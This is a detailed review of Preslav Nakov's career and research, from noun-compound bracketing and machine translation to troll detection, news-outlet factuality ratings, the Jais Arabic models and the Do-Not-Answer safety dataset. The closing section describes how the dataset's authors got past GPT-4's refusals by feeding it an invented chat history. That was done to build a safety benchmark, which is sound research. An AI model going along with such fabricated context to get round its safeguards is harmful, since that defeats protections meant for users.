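# Preslav Nakov: career and research from Sofia and Berkeley to Qatar and Abu Dhabi

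## Who is Preslav Nakov, and how did he come to study language by computer?

Preslav Nakov is a computer scientist who was born in Veliko Turnovo, Bulgaria, on 26 January 1977. He works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science concerned with programs that analyse, translate or produce human language. He chairs the NLP department at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. His best-known research is on disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread with intent to deceive or harm. He took up that subject only after years of programming contests and work on algorithms and the grammar of English nouns.

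NLP has changed its methods twice. Early programs relied on handwritten rules, and the results were often modest. Vanderwende's 1994 system, which combined rules with dictionary-like resources, sorted pairs of nouns into 13 kinds of relation and got 52% of them right. Statistical methods then replaced many of the rules with counts from large collections of text. Nakov's doctoral dissertation, *Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* (2007), was inspired by a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, whose programs had to choose between commonly confused words such as "principle" and "principal". Accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text, and even the worst algorithm did well once it had enough data. Most of the field now builds on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. Nakov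 trained during the statistical period, and his dissertation relies heavily on counting and doesn't use LLMs.

### Veliko Turnovo, Sofia and London

Nakov attended the Vasil Drumev mathematics school in Veliko Turnovo and left in 1996 with a national diploma. According to the President of Bulgaria's *Preslav Nakov (2003)* (2012), a short prizewinner's profile, the diploma recognised achievement in the natural sciences, but MBZUAI's staff biography, *Preslav Nakov*, gives the subjects as computer science and philosophy and describes the diploma as one of 54 at national level. The President's profile also credits him with numerous awards from student programming contests but doesn't name them.

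He went on to study informatics at Sofia University, where he won the Rector's award for best student in 1997/98. The President's profile lists only a bachelor's degree from there, but the title page of his dissertation, which is better evidence, lists a master's degree ("Magistar") from 2001. His master's thesis adviser was Galia Angelova, whom he thanks in the dissertation as the first person to introduce him to computational linguistics. Angelova had come from another part of computing, with a doctorate on query optimisation in databases, according to the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences' *Curriculum Vitae of Prof. Galia Angelova*.

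Accounts of his early teaching posts differ. The President of Bulgaria's profile lists him as an assistant professor of algebra at University College London in 1998–99, then a "lecturer and professor" at Sofia from 1999 to 2002. Other accounts describe him as a teaching assistant in Sofia who spent the spring of 1999 as a guest lecturer in London. The second version is much more plausible, because he was 22 that spring and two years short of his master's degree. "Assistant professor" may just be a loose translation of a junior Bulgarian teaching rank.

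The contests led to a Bulgarian textbook, which Nakov wrote with Panayot Dobrikov. It covers algorithms, data structures and competitive programming. Its title translates as *Programming = ++Algorithms;*, a joke using the C instruction "++", which adds one to a number. Svetlin Nakov, a relative, announced on his website in February 2013 that readers could download the book free, and called it one of the best-known of its kind in Bulgaria. IOAI's *2024 Speakers*, the programme of an international school contest in artificial intelligence, describes Preslav Nakov as author of the country's "favorite textbooks on algorithms". Since one judgment comes from a relative and the other from an event advertising its keynote speaker, neither establishes how widely Bulgarian students used the book.

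Preslav Nakov can be confused with his brother Svetlin Nakov, also a computer scientist, who has written far more programming manuals. Svetlin finished second to Preslav in the 2003 competition for Bulgaria's John Atanasoff presidential award, according to the President of Bulgaria's *Svetlin Nakov (2004)* (2012). Preslav wrote the textbook with Dobrikov, although the announcement is on Svetlin's site.

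The number of books Preslav has written is also unclear. The President's profile gives six, while MBZUAI counts three: two on algorithms and *Semantic Relations Between Nominals*, which he wrote with three co-authors. Neither source provides a full list of titles, so the difference could come from editions, smaller manuals or a mistake.

### Berkeley and the BioText project

A ten-month Fulbright scholarship and a university fellowship supported Nakov at the University of California, Berkeley in 2002/03. He stayed for a doctorate in computer science. His adviser was Marti Hearst, who co-chaired his dissertation committee with Dan Klein.

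Hearst's group ran BioText, a project to help biologists and medical researchers find and combine information in the scientific literature. Its most visible product was a free search engine. Biologists often look for a paper by its figures, but the usual tools searched only titles and abstracts. *BioText Search Engine* (Hearst, Divoli and colleagues, 2007), which Nakov co-wrote, describes how the engine also searched figure captions and could show many figures on the same topic in a grid. The engine covered the open-access journals in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical papers (BioMed Central, *BioText*, 2007).

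Nakov's own early contribution was an idea for using the sentences in which scientists cite other papers. These sentences usually restate what the cited paper found, so a much-cited paper collects dozens of short restatements of roughly the same facts by different authors. In 2004 Nakov, Ariel Schwartz and Hearst named these sentences "citances" and proposed using them to build sets of synonyms, summarise papers and fill databases. *Blind Men and Elephants* (Elkiss, Shen and colleagues, 2007) credits the three with coining the word and with using citances to learn paraphrases automatically from biomedical papers. However, a citing sentence can present a preliminary result as established fact, and a program that reads only citances cannot detect the error.

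In 2005 he was also a visiting researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, according to *User:Preslav*, a biography on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main learned society for NLP. That year he and Hearst published the first version of the method that became his dissertation.

### The dissertation: which nouns belong together?

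Biomedical text is full of noun compounds, sequences of nouns that act as one noun. "Liver cell antibody" and "liver cell line" are both three nouns in a row, so a program that uses only parts of speech can't tell them apart. But a liver cell antibody is an antibody that targets liver cells, so the first two nouns group together, as in "[liver cell] antibody". A liver cell line is a cell line derived from the liver, so the last two nouns group together, as in "liver [cell line]". Linguists call these groupings left and right bracketing. A program that chooses the wrong one will misread what the phrase refers to. Longer compounds such as "colon cancer tumor suppressor protein" break down into a series of the same three-noun decisions.

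The standard approach was to count. Call the three nouns w1, w2 and w3, and let #(w1,w2) be the number of times w1 comes directly before w2. For this number Nakov took the count of pages that a search engine reported for the exact phrase. There were two ways to compare the counts:

- **Adjacency** compares #(w1,w2) with #(w2,w3). If the first is larger, the program predicts left; if the second is larger, right.
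- **Dependency** compares #(w1,w2) with #(w1,w3), and decides in the same way.

Nakov says both models are useful because a compound can be right-bracketed for two different reasons. In "home health care", the words "health care" form a unit, which "home" then modifies. The adjacency model can detect this because it looks at how strongly the second and third words are associated. In "adult male rat", "adult" and "male" each describe the rat separately, and their order could be reversed. The dependency model suits this case because it looks for a direct link between the first and third words. Each model could fail on the kind of compound that suits the other. For example, hardly anyone writes "liver line", so the dependency model would probably bracket "liver cell line" to the left, which is wrong.

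Raw counts also tend to be higher for common words, so Nakov tried several corrected scores. One was the conditional probability #(wi,wj)/#(wj), the share of the second word's occurrences in which the first word precedes it. Another was pointwise mutual information, log [N × #(wi,wj) / (#(wi) × #(wj))], where N is the total number of word pairs on the Web, which he estimated at about 8 trillion (8 billion pages of 1,000 words each). In the dependency comparison, these two scores always give the same answer because w1 appears on both sides and its frequency cancels out. A chi-square score, which measures how far a pair's count departs from what chance would produce, did slightly better than either.

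Nakov added evidence that writers leave unintentionally. The hyphen in "cell-cycle analysis" shows that "cell" and "cycle" belong together, which is a left grouping. The possessive in "brain stem's cells" also indicates a left grouping, while the one in "brain's stem cells" indicates a right grouping. Brackets can be clues too, as in "growth factor (beta)", which indicates a left grouping, and so can capital letters, slashes and abbreviations. Each of these clues is rare, but the Web is big enough to supply them for many compounds. Search engines ignored punctuation, so he could not search for a hyphen directly. Instead, he downloaded up to 1,000 result snippets per compound, searched them for the patterns, and compared the number of left and right clues.

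Nakov also used paraphrases as evidence. If people write "stem cells from the brain", they keep "stem cells" together, which supports right bracketing of "brain stem cells", while "cells from the brain stem" supports left bracketing. He generated hundreds of such phrases, using a long list of prepositions and linking phrases such as "derived from" and "used in", and added up the page counts for each bracketing.

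His running example, "health care reform", shows the arithmetic. The counts below are Google's at the time, with plural forms included.

| What the query tests | For [health care] reform | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring nouns written as one | "healthcare": 98,633,000 | "carereform": 498 |
| First noun joined to second or to third | "healthcare": 98,633,000 | "healthreform": 27,882 |
| The whole compound with two nouns joined | "healthcare reform": 745,700 | "health carereform": 304 |
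| Another word inserted at the break | "health care (word) reform": 635,701 | "health (word) care reform": 272,601 |
| Nouns reordered | "reform health care": 138,010 | "care reform health": 25,020 |

Every row points left, but the first ratio is nearly 200,000 to one and the fourth is only slightly more than two to one. Nakov's final system ignored the size of these ratios. It gave one vote each to eight of his tests, including chi-square adjacency and dependency, two of the joined-word tests, paraphrases, and the pooled punctuation clues.

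### How well it worked

He tested the system on two collections. The first was the field's usual benchmark, 244 compounds that Mark Lauer had taken from an encyclopedia for his 1995 dissertation. Of these, 163 are left-bracketed, so a program that always guesses left scores 66.8%. Nakov built the second from the 500 most frequent three-noun compounds in 1.4 million biomedical abstracts. He and a student with a background in biology labelled them independently, agreed on 82% at first, discussed the rest, and set aside 70 as ambiguous. That left 430, of which 84% are left-bracketed.

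| Method | Encyclopedia set, % correct | Biomedical set, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess left | 66.8 | 84.0 |
| Adjacency (chi-square) | 75.4 | 88.1 |
| Dependency (chi-square) | 79.9 | 88.4 |
| Paraphrases | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Punctuation and similar clues | 85.5 | 88.8 |
| Vote, with a default guess for ties | 89.3 | 95.3 |

On the encyclopedia set, the paraphrases and the punctuation clues each gave an answer for just under 90% of the compounds, and their scores are based only on those compounds.

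Lauer's best system had reached 80.7% on the same 244 compounds, and a difference of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The comparison with the strongest rival is less certain. Roxana Girju and colleagues had reported 83.1% in 2005 with a system that learned from hand-labelled examples, but they used a reshuffled test set that only partly overlapped with Lauer's, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.0485 against the usual threshold of 0.05). When Lauer showed people the compounds without any context, they matched his labels 81.5% of the time.

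The biomedical result is also impressive, and combining the clues worked much better than using them individually. Clues for left bracketing were usually correct, but they had a large advantage because 84% of the compounds in the set are left-bracketed. Clues for right bracketing were often wrong more than half the time. A hyphen between the second and third nouns, as in "brain stem-cells", gave the correct answer for only 25% of the compounds where it appeared. Nakov's explanation is that a writer may use that hyphen to attach "cells" to the whole of "brain stem".

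The method may not have needed the Web for specialist vocabulary. Nakov repeated the biomedical test using counts from the 1.4 million abstracts alone, which he estimated to be a tiny fraction of what Google indexed. He scored 92.2% on the 232 compounds he tried, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the Web result. The abstracts were nearly useless for everyday vocabulary, because they contained paraphrases for only 23 of Lauer's 244 compounds, and about half of them were misleading.

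### The trouble with search-engine counts

Nakov devoted a whole chapter to the problems with page counts, which affect any method that relies on them. Search engines matched phrases across punctuation, so "if you care about health, care about fitness" counted as a use of "health care". They also did not distinguish "care" the noun from "care" the verb. Google and Yahoo! rounded their totals, and some totals were clearly inflated. Google reported 10,200 pages for "searches engines" but could show only 340. The indexes also changed constantly, and different machines at the same company could return different results for the same query.

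To find out how much this mattered, he ran 14 of the counting methods on Lauer's compounds with several search engines, on dates between April 2005 and October 2007. He concluded that the variation was mostly not statistically significant and that such experiments were "relatively stable and reproducible". That seems a little generous, because with MSN Search the chi-square dependency method scored 70.1% on 1 May 2005 and 79.9% on 7 June. The difference was significant, and larger than the gap between his final system and Lauer's best. The score of one joined-word test changed by 20 points in nine days. With only 244 compounds, smaller changes can easily fall short of statistical significance. Nakov acknowledged that nobody could rerun the experiment exactly, because the index of a given day is gone. By late 2007 MSN Search had a new name, had started to round its counts, and generally gave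 worse results.

Half of the dissertation was about bracketing, and the other half was about how the nouns in a compound relate to each other. Nakov searched the Web for verbs that express the relation. A query for "mosquito that (word) malaria" returns "carries", "spreads", "causes" and "transmits", which together describe a malaria mosquito better than any single label from a linguist's list. He then used these paraphrases in machine translation. Translation programs of the time learned from pairs of matching sentences in two languages, and such pairs were expensive. Nakov's program created more of them by rewriting the noun phrases on one side, for example turning "WTO Geneva headquarters" into "Geneva headquarters of the WTO". In English-to-Spanish tests on the proceedings of the European Parliament, this improved translation by a third to a half as much as doubling the training data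 would have. By the time Nakov (2010) presented this work at Cambridge, in *The Web as an Implicit Training Set*, he was a researcher at the National University of Singapore.

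## What did he work on in Singapore and Qatar, and how did he turn to disinformation?

Nakov finished his doctorate in 2007 and returned briefly to Bulgaria. The biography on the ACL wiki lists him on the research staff of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences in 2008 and as a research fellow at the National University of Singapore from 2008 to 2011. He was also an honorary lecturer at Sofia University in 2008 and resumed that role in 2014. From Singapore he went to the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha, where he stayed until he moved to MBZUAI in 2022.

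These biographies omit his starting date at QCRI, but he was there by May 2012, when a journal published Nakov and Ng's *Improving Statistical Machine Translation for a Resource-Poor Language Using Related Resource-Rich Languages* (2012) with a QCRI address for him. He had submitted the paper in October 2010, while still in Singapore.

MBZUAI gives only his last rank at QCRI, principal scientist. He was a senior scientist on 26 December 2018, when he signed a blog post, *"Fake News" at QCRI* (2018), and a principal scientist by 6 October 2019, the date of HBKU's *Fighting Disinformation at the Source* (2019). He seems to have been promoted between those dates, after his studies of internet trolls and his first paper on rating news outlets.

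### Borrowing from a related language

In Singapore, Nakov returned to a problem from his dissertation, the shortage of sentences paired with their translations for training translation programs. Most of the world's 6,500 or more languages had very few such pairs. At Berkeley he had created extra pairs by rewriting noun phrases. In Singapore he and Hwee Tou Ng, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, used pairs from a related language instead.

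In *Improved Statistical Machine Translation for Resource-Poor Languages Using Related Resource-Rich Languages*, Nakov and Ng (2009) used Malay to improve translation from Indonesian into English. Speakers of either language can understand much of the other, but the vocabulary differs. Malay loanwords tend to follow English, while Indonesian loanwords tend to follow Dutch, so "television" is "televisyen" in Malay and "televisi" in Indonesian. Some words look the same but have different meanings, such as "polisi", which means "policy" in Malay and "police" in Indonesian.

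A translation program of that period first aligned each pair of sentences by working out which words matched. It then collected matching phrases, with probabilities, in a phrase table, which it used to translate new text. The simplest way to use Malay was to add its sentences to the Indonesian ones. But the far more numerous Malay sentences would dominate the statistics, so the program might translate the Indonesian "polisi" as "policy". Two separate phrase tables would avoid this, but then the Malay sentences couldn't help to align the Indonesian ones. Rare words need that help most, because alignment programs tend to match a rare word with too many words in the other sentence.

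Nakov and Ng combined the two approaches:

1. Repeat the Indonesian–English sentences until they roughly balance the Malay–English ones, put the two collections together, and align all the words. Then discard everything except one copy of the Indonesian–English sentences and its alignments, and build a phrase table from that copy.
2. Put together one copy of each collection, align the words again, and build a second phrase table, which also includes phrases from Malay.
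3. Merge the tables. Keep every entry in the first table, and add entries from the second only where the first has none. Label each entry with its origin, and let the program learn from a separate set of sentences how much weight to give the labels.

They extracted 28,383 Indonesian–English sentence pairs from the Web and used up to 160,000 Malay–English pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The scores below are for 2,000 test sentences, with all 160,000 Malay–English pairs.

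| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Indonesian data only | 23.80 |
| One copy of each collection | 24.43 |
| Two phrase tables, built separately and merged | 24.79 |
| Sixteen copies of the Indonesian data, one of the Malay | 25.00 |
| Full procedure | 25.15 |

The gain of 1.35 points was statistically significant, but adding the Malay data and repeating the Indonesian data to balance it gained 1.20 points on its own. The full procedure's lead of 0.15 over that simpler method was not significant. Its advantage was clearer when there was less Malay data. With 10,000 Malay–English pairs, it scored 24.51, a statistically significant improvement over the balanced mixture's 24.29.

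Borrowing helped more when the first language had less data of its own. In another test, Nakov and Ng limited themselves to 10,000 Spanish–English pairs and added 1.23 million Portuguese–English ones. They first respelled the Portuguese words to look Spanish, for example by changing the ending "-ção" to "-ción". The score rose from 22.87 to 26.24, higher than the 25.80 they got with 40,000 Spanish–English pairs alone. With 320,000 Spanish–English pairs, the gain shrank to 0.24 and was no longer significant.

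The procedure is now obsolete. Neural networks have replaced phrase tables, and one network can learn many languages together, so related languages can share data without a separate merging step.

### Paid trolls in Bulgarian news forums

At QCRI, Nakov worked in the Arabic language group. According to ACL, he helped lead a joint project on Arabic speech and text with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2013. A second project with MIT, begun in 2016, had "fact verification" in its title. By then he was already studying disinformation, starting with Bulgarian politics.

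During the 2013 and 2014 protests against the Bulgarian government, its supporters and opponents argued in the comment sections of news sites. Bivol, an independent Bulgarian news outlet, published leaked documents and alleged that the ruling Socialist party was using European Parliament money to pay people to post comments. One document offered 250 comments a month from invented users with "varied, typical and evolving profiles". A public relations agency allegedly hired the commenters and told them what to write, according to the abstract of a talk by Nakov in the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences' *Dr. Preslav Nakov (Qatar Computing Research Institute, HBKU)*.

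Nakov and three colleagues in Bulgaria tried to detect such "opinion manipulation trolls" automatically in a 2015 paper whose online copy dates from 2021 (Mihaylov, Koychev and colleagues, *Exposing Paid Opinion Manipulation Trolls*). They collected 1.9 million comments by 14,598 users from the forum of the newspaper Dnevnik. The leak identified only 15 paid trolls, far too few to train a program, so they trained it on 314 users whom at least five other people had called trolls and 314 frequent commenters whom nobody had. Then they tested whether it could recognise the paid trolls. They left out vocabulary and used mainly behaviour, such as when people posted, how often they replied to others, and how readers voted on their comments.

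Only four of the paid trolls had posted 100 comments or more, so the main test had just eight users, four paid and four ordinary. The program found three of the four paid trolls and flagged no ordinary users. That is promising, but with eight users, one different result would change the accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Without readers' votes, the program found none of the paid trolls. Using only the day of the week, it found all four but also flagged one ordinary user. The paid trolls wrote mostly on working days and during office hours, as people do when commenting is their job. The program missed most paid trolls with fewer than 40 comments.

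Mihaylov and colleagues admitted that training on accusations was "much of a witch hunt", because users can accuse each other by mistake or on purpose, and trolls can accuse innocent people.

The next study, from 2016, looked at individual comments (Mihaylov and Nakov, *Hunting for Troll Comments in News Community Forums*, online copy 2019). The leaked documents included 650 comments that paid trolls had posted on the Dnevnik forum. For each one, Mihaylov and Nakov picked a random ordinary comment from the same discussion, so guessing would be right half the time. Their program was right 81% of the time. It was right 76% of the time using only the words, and 73% using only the time of posting and the comment's place in the discussion. They suggested that paid trolls have a narrower vocabulary because they must defend points that someone else has chosen.

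They also concluded that paid trolls post at much the same times as everyone else, which is hard to reconcile with the office-hours pattern in the 2015 study. They took both kinds of comment from the same discussion, which may have hidden some of the difference. A more serious concern is that Mihaylov and Nakov don't mention keeping each person's comments together when they split the data into training and test sets. If the same trolls appeared in both, the program may partly have learned to recognise individual writers.

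### From checking claims to rating outlets

Nakov then moved from studying the people who spread false information to studying the information itself. He co-wrote *In Search of Credible News* in 2016 and two more papers in 2017, one on a filter for fake news and clickbait and the other on fully automated fact-checking using the Web as evidence. Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues explain in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources* (2018) that such systems depend heavily on judging whether each article that mentions a claim agrees with it and whether the article's source is trustworthy. Few researchers had studied the trustworthiness of sources as a separate problem, so Baly, Nakov and their colleagues at MIT and in Sofia took it up.

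They had a practical reason to rate whole outlets. Human fact-checkers are slow, and a correction usually arrives after the false story has spread. Automatic checkers were less accurate, and people generally didn't trust them. But a site that has published false stories before will probably do so again. If someone has already rated the site, readers can make a first estimate of a new story's reliability as soon as it appears. Fact-checking organisations kept lists of unreliable sites, but the lists were incomplete and soon out of date. A program could extend them to sites that nobody had assessed.

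The labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose staff had rated more than 2,000 news sites by hand. Baly and colleagues used the 1,066 sites that had ratings for both factuality and political bias. Of these, 542 were rated high for factuality, 268 mixed and 256 low. The team downloaded between 10 and 100 articles from each site, 94,814 in all, and calculated 141 measures for every article, including sentiment, readability and the use of words that signal bias. They averaged these measures for each site and added information from outside the articles. They trained the program on four-fifths of the sites and used it to rate the remaining fifth, then repeated this until the program had rated every site once.

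| Information the program had | Examples | Factuality, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "high") | | 50.8 |
| Web traffic | Popularity rank | 50.8 |
| Web address | Length, hyphens, endings such as ".co" | 53.3 |
| Twitter account | Age, verified status, self-description | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia page | Whether one exists, and its text | 62.3 |
| Text of the articles | Sentiment, readability, loaded words | 64.4 |
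| All of these | | 65.5 |

The full system got 65.48% right, against 50.84% for always guessing "high", but it still misjudged about one site in three. The article text accounted for most of the system's accuracy, and everything else together added only about one point. Knowing only whether the outlet had a Wikipedia page was enough for 59.1%. Always guessing "high" did as well as it did only because half the sites had a high rating. On a measure that gives the three categories equal weight, it scored 22.5, while the system scored 59.9.

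Political bias was harder to predict. The program correctly classified 68.9% of sites as left, centre or right, against a baseline of 51.3%. On a seven-point scale from extreme left to extreme right, it classified 39.9% correctly, against a baseline of 24.7%.

### The limits of rating an outlet

A rating for an outlet doesn't show whether a particular claim is true, because good newspapers make mistakes and conspiracy sites may still report some facts correctly. Baly and colleagues criticised other researchers for testing fake-news detectors on the assumption that every article is as reliable as the site it came from.

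Nakov (2020), in *Can We Spot the "Fake News" Before It Was Even Written?*, replied that a rating gives only an "initial (imperfect) idea" of how far to trust a story. Its other use is as one ingredient in checking a claim, which he expressed in a formula:

factuality(claim) = sum over all articles of [reliability(article) × stance(article, claim)]

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. Stance is 1 if the article agrees with the claim, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 if it does neither. If two articles with a reliability of 0.9 reject a claim and one with a reliability of 0.2 supports it, the total is −0.9 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −1.6, so the claim is probably false. Nakov adds that support from an unreliable article should count against a claim, but his formula only gives such an article little weight, because reliability never falls below zero. He does call the formula an oversimplification.

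He was similarly cautious when he told MIT News (2018) that the system was a work in progress and would work best alongside traditional fact-checkers. This answers the objection about single claims well, but the labels are still a problem. An accuracy of 65% means that the program's ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check 65% of the time, and if the website's staff misjudged an outlet, the program was trained on that mistake. Wikipedia may add to the problem, since an outlet's page can already describe it as a source of false stories. To that extent the program repeats an outlet's existing reputation, which is least useful for a new outlet that doesn't have one. Baly and colleagues also noted that the left–right scale used for the political labels suits Western countries, and that a scale from Islamist to secular might matter more in the Muslim world.

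Later researchers have mostly tried to improve the ratings with new kinds of evidence. The same group added information about outlets' social media audiences in *What Was Written vs. Who Read It* (2020) and reported "sizable improvements" on the same dataset. In *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021), Nakov, Sencar and colleagues argued for predicting factuality and bias together, because highly biased outlets are less likely to be factual, but the evidence for this was mixed. In 2019 the group had found that joint prediction beat separate prediction, though the scores were slightly lower than in 2018.

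*Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023) comes closer to answering the objection, because it classifies individual sentences and uses them to explain an outlet's overall reliability. *Mapping the Media Landscape* (2024) uses the way news sites interact on the Web instead of article text. Its best method scored 98.7 out of 100 at recognising outlets with low factuality but only 71.6 for those with high factuality. One suspected reason for the higher score is that the method unintentionally picked up how long each site had existed. Nakov was still working on the problem in 2025, when he co-wrote a conference paper that rates outlets by the audiences they share.

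### Tanbih and the language of propaganda

The outlet ratings became part of Tanbih, a project that Nakov led at QCRI from 2018 in collaboration with MIT. It aimed to limit the effect of disinformation, propaganda and media bias by making people aware of what they were reading. Defense One's *Author Archive* describes the goal as helping users "step out of their bubble".

Its main product was a website that aggregated news from many outlets. As Nakov describes it, each outlet had a profile showing its predicted factuality, its political leaning, and how much propaganda it published. The profile also covered the outlet's stance on various topics and how it usually framed the news, for example as a matter of economics or law. The site warned readers when an article was likely to be propaganda. It mixed Arabic and English stories and used machine translation so that people could read all of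 them in either language. Users could also compare how outlets covered a subject such as Brexit or COVID-19. The team also built a browser plug-in and a fact-checking bot for Twitter, and partners including Al Jazeera connected their own software to Tanbih.

By 2020 the project had produced more than 30 publications and received coverage from over 100 media outlets. Its purpose was to help readers get better at judging the news, and these figures don't measure whether they did.

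Tanbih measured propaganda separately because, in Nakov's words, "weaponized news do not need to lie". A writer can mislead people with true but carefully selected facts, or with an emotional account of a real event, and a factuality score may miss both. In 2019 he and his colleagues began to analyze propaganda within articles, in work that included *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*. The program marks individual passages and names the technique in each, such as name-calling or an appeal to fear, instead of giving the whole text one score.

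In the abstract of another talk, he presented this highlighting as a way to explain the program's judgement (Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, *Dr. Preslav Nakov (Qatar Computing Research Institute)*). Readers can look at the marked passage and decide whether the label fits, which is a clear advantage over an outlet rating. A later research contest extended the approach to news in several languages, and teams had to identify both how articles framed their subjects and how they tried to persuade (Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues, *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, 2023).

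## What has he built and argued for at MBZUAI?

MBZUAI's *On a mission to end fake news* (9 July 2022) introduced Nakov, who had "recently" joined the university, as a professor and acting deputy chair of the NLP department. He was department chair by the time MBZUAI published *Tackling human-written disinformation and machine hallucinations* (26 January 2024).

The department teaches master's and doctoral students and researches subjects such as LLMs, machine translation, speech recognition and Arabic. MBZUAI's *Natural Language Processing Research Department* lists 17 faculty members, including one adjunct and one affiliated professor. Nakov also works with the university's Institute of Foundation Models, which builds and releases LLMs. Its models include Jais for Arabic, Nanda for Hindi and Sherkala for Kazakh.

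Nakov's biographies differ on his part in these models. The one for his January 2025 talk, *Towards Truly Open, Language-Specific, Safe, Factual, and Specialized Large Language Models*, places him in "the core team" behind Jais and Nanda. The one for his 2026 lecture, *Human or AI?*, says he "led the teams" behind all three. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Jais, lists him 29th of 31 authors. Senior researchers usually come last on such lists, so he probably helped to direct the work, but many other people built the model.

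### Why Arabic needed its own model

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but developers trained most early LLMs mainly on English, which made the models inefficient at handling Arabic. An LLM processes text as tokens, which are chunks of letters from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary comes mostly from English, common English words are single tokens, while Arabic words break up into pieces of one or two letters. In September 2025 slides for a later version of his talk, Nakov gives averages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 of 4.32 letters per token in English and 1.38 in Arabic.

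Sahu and colleagues measured 4.17 tokens per Arabic word with the vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and 1.05 with the vocabulary they built for Jais. At about four tokens per word, a model can take in a quarter as much Arabic text at once as it could at one. In his slides, Nakov also puts the increase in computation at 17 times. That figure, roughly the square of 4.2, applies to the step in which a model compares every token with every other. The rest of the computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total increase is smaller.

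The bigger obstacle was a lack of text. English collections of up to two trillion tokens were available, and Sahu and colleagues had 55 billion tokens of Arabic. They trained Jais as follows:

1. They cleaned the Arabic text and added machine translations of English Wikipedia articles and books, which brought it to 72 billion tokens.
2. They repeated this text 1.6 times, for 116 billion tokens, and mixed it with 232 billion tokens of English and 46 billion of computer code.
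3. They trained a network with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the next token in this mixture.
4. They trained it further on 3.6 million Arabic and 6 million English examples of instructions with good responses, and then on examples about safety.

The team made English the largest part of the mixture because they expected knowledge and reasoning to carry over between the languages, and they reported that this happened.

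Drawing on this work, Nakov advises training a foundation model instead of only teaching an existing one to follow instructions, and testing the model in its intended language. Nanda and Sherkala were built by a shorter route than Jais. Their full names, Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat and Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat, indicate that both start from Meta's models.

### Are they the best of their kind?

Nakov's 2026 lecture biography calls Jais "the world's best open-source Arabic-centric LLM" and makes similar claims for Nanda and Sherkala as open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. The evidence is best for Arabic, because MBZUAI and its partners Inception and Cerebras tested a new generation against many rivals in *Jais 2* (2026). They trained its two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from scratch on over 600 billion tokens of Arabic and about 1.6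 trillion of other material. These are the larger model's scores on six multiple-choice tests, beside two rivals of similar size:

| Test (% correct) | Jais 2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic grammar | 87.90 | 72.71 | 58.49 |
| Questions written for Arabic (ArabicMMLU) | 80.27 | 69.65 | 71.39 |
| Classification and reading | 84.47 | 80.22 | 78.02 |
| Truthfulness and safety | 91.44 | 87.76 | 88.15 |
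| General knowledge, translated from English | 68.22 | 67.82 | 72.11 |
| School examinations | 63.87 | 67.23 | 59.03 |
| Average | 79.36 | 74.23 | 71.20 |

Most of the lead over Llama comes from the first two tests. Nakov helped write ArabicMMLU with colleagues from MBZUAI and Inception, so some of the people who built the model also built the test. Jais 2 also led on AraGen, a 279-question test in which an LLM marks written answers, scoring 70.71 against 62.58 for Qwen.

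The older Jais models do much worse. The best of them averaged 63.77 on the same six tests, behind two smaller Arabic-centric models, Fanar (68.97) and ALLaM (67.29). By this measure, the claim that Jais was the "world's best" was out of date before its second generation appeared.

Jais 2 is a strong open model for Arabic, but the models it was tested against date from 2024 and 2025. Closed models, which people can use but not download, were better at some tasks. In one test of translation to and from Arabic dialects, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 20.30 BLEU and GPT-5 19.16, both well ahead of Jais 2. In another test, of translation into dialects, Jais 2 ranks first among open models according to the accompanying text, but in the table it scores 19.68 and the older Llama 3.1 scores 25.20. Llama's lead comes from translating Standard Arabic, where a model may score well by changing very little.

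The biography gives no test results for Nanda and Sherkala. Both were built on Meta models from 2024. The superlatives come from the biography itself. Nakov has warned against relying on rankings. One part of his 2025 slides is titled "Leaderboards are an Illusion", and he recommends having people judge a model's answers as well.

### Do-Not-Answer

Developers also need to know whether a model will refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 the companies behind the leading models kept most of their collections of harmful prompts private. Nakov and four colleagues published an open collection, *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), with 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline or challenge. The prompts cover five areas of risk and 12 types of harm.

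| Area of risk | Prompts | Types of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | 248 | Revealing private or sensitive information |
| Malicious uses | 243 | Helping with crime, unethical acts or disinformation |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 176 | Stereotypes, hate speech, adult content |
| Misinformation | 155 | False claims, bad medical or legal advice |
| Human–chatbot interaction | 117 | Mental health crises, treating a chatbot as a person |

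The team used GPT-4 to write most of the questions. The model tended to refuse, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already listed the kinds of questions an assistant shouldn't answer, then asked for more examples. They edited or removed questions that could be read as harmless, such as "How can I scare someone?"

They put the prompts to six models, and three people independently judged all 5,634 answers and then settled their disagreements. The judges sorted the answers into six kinds: refusing, disputing the question's premise, presenting both sides, answering with a warning, admitting not to know, and simply doing as asked. Generally, only the last kind counted as harmful.

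Llama 2 gave 3 harmful answers, ChatGPT 14, Claude 16, GPT-4 23, Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85. Even the worst model was harmless 90.9% of the time, which makes it hard to tell good models apart. The order of ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4 depends on a difference of only nine answers.

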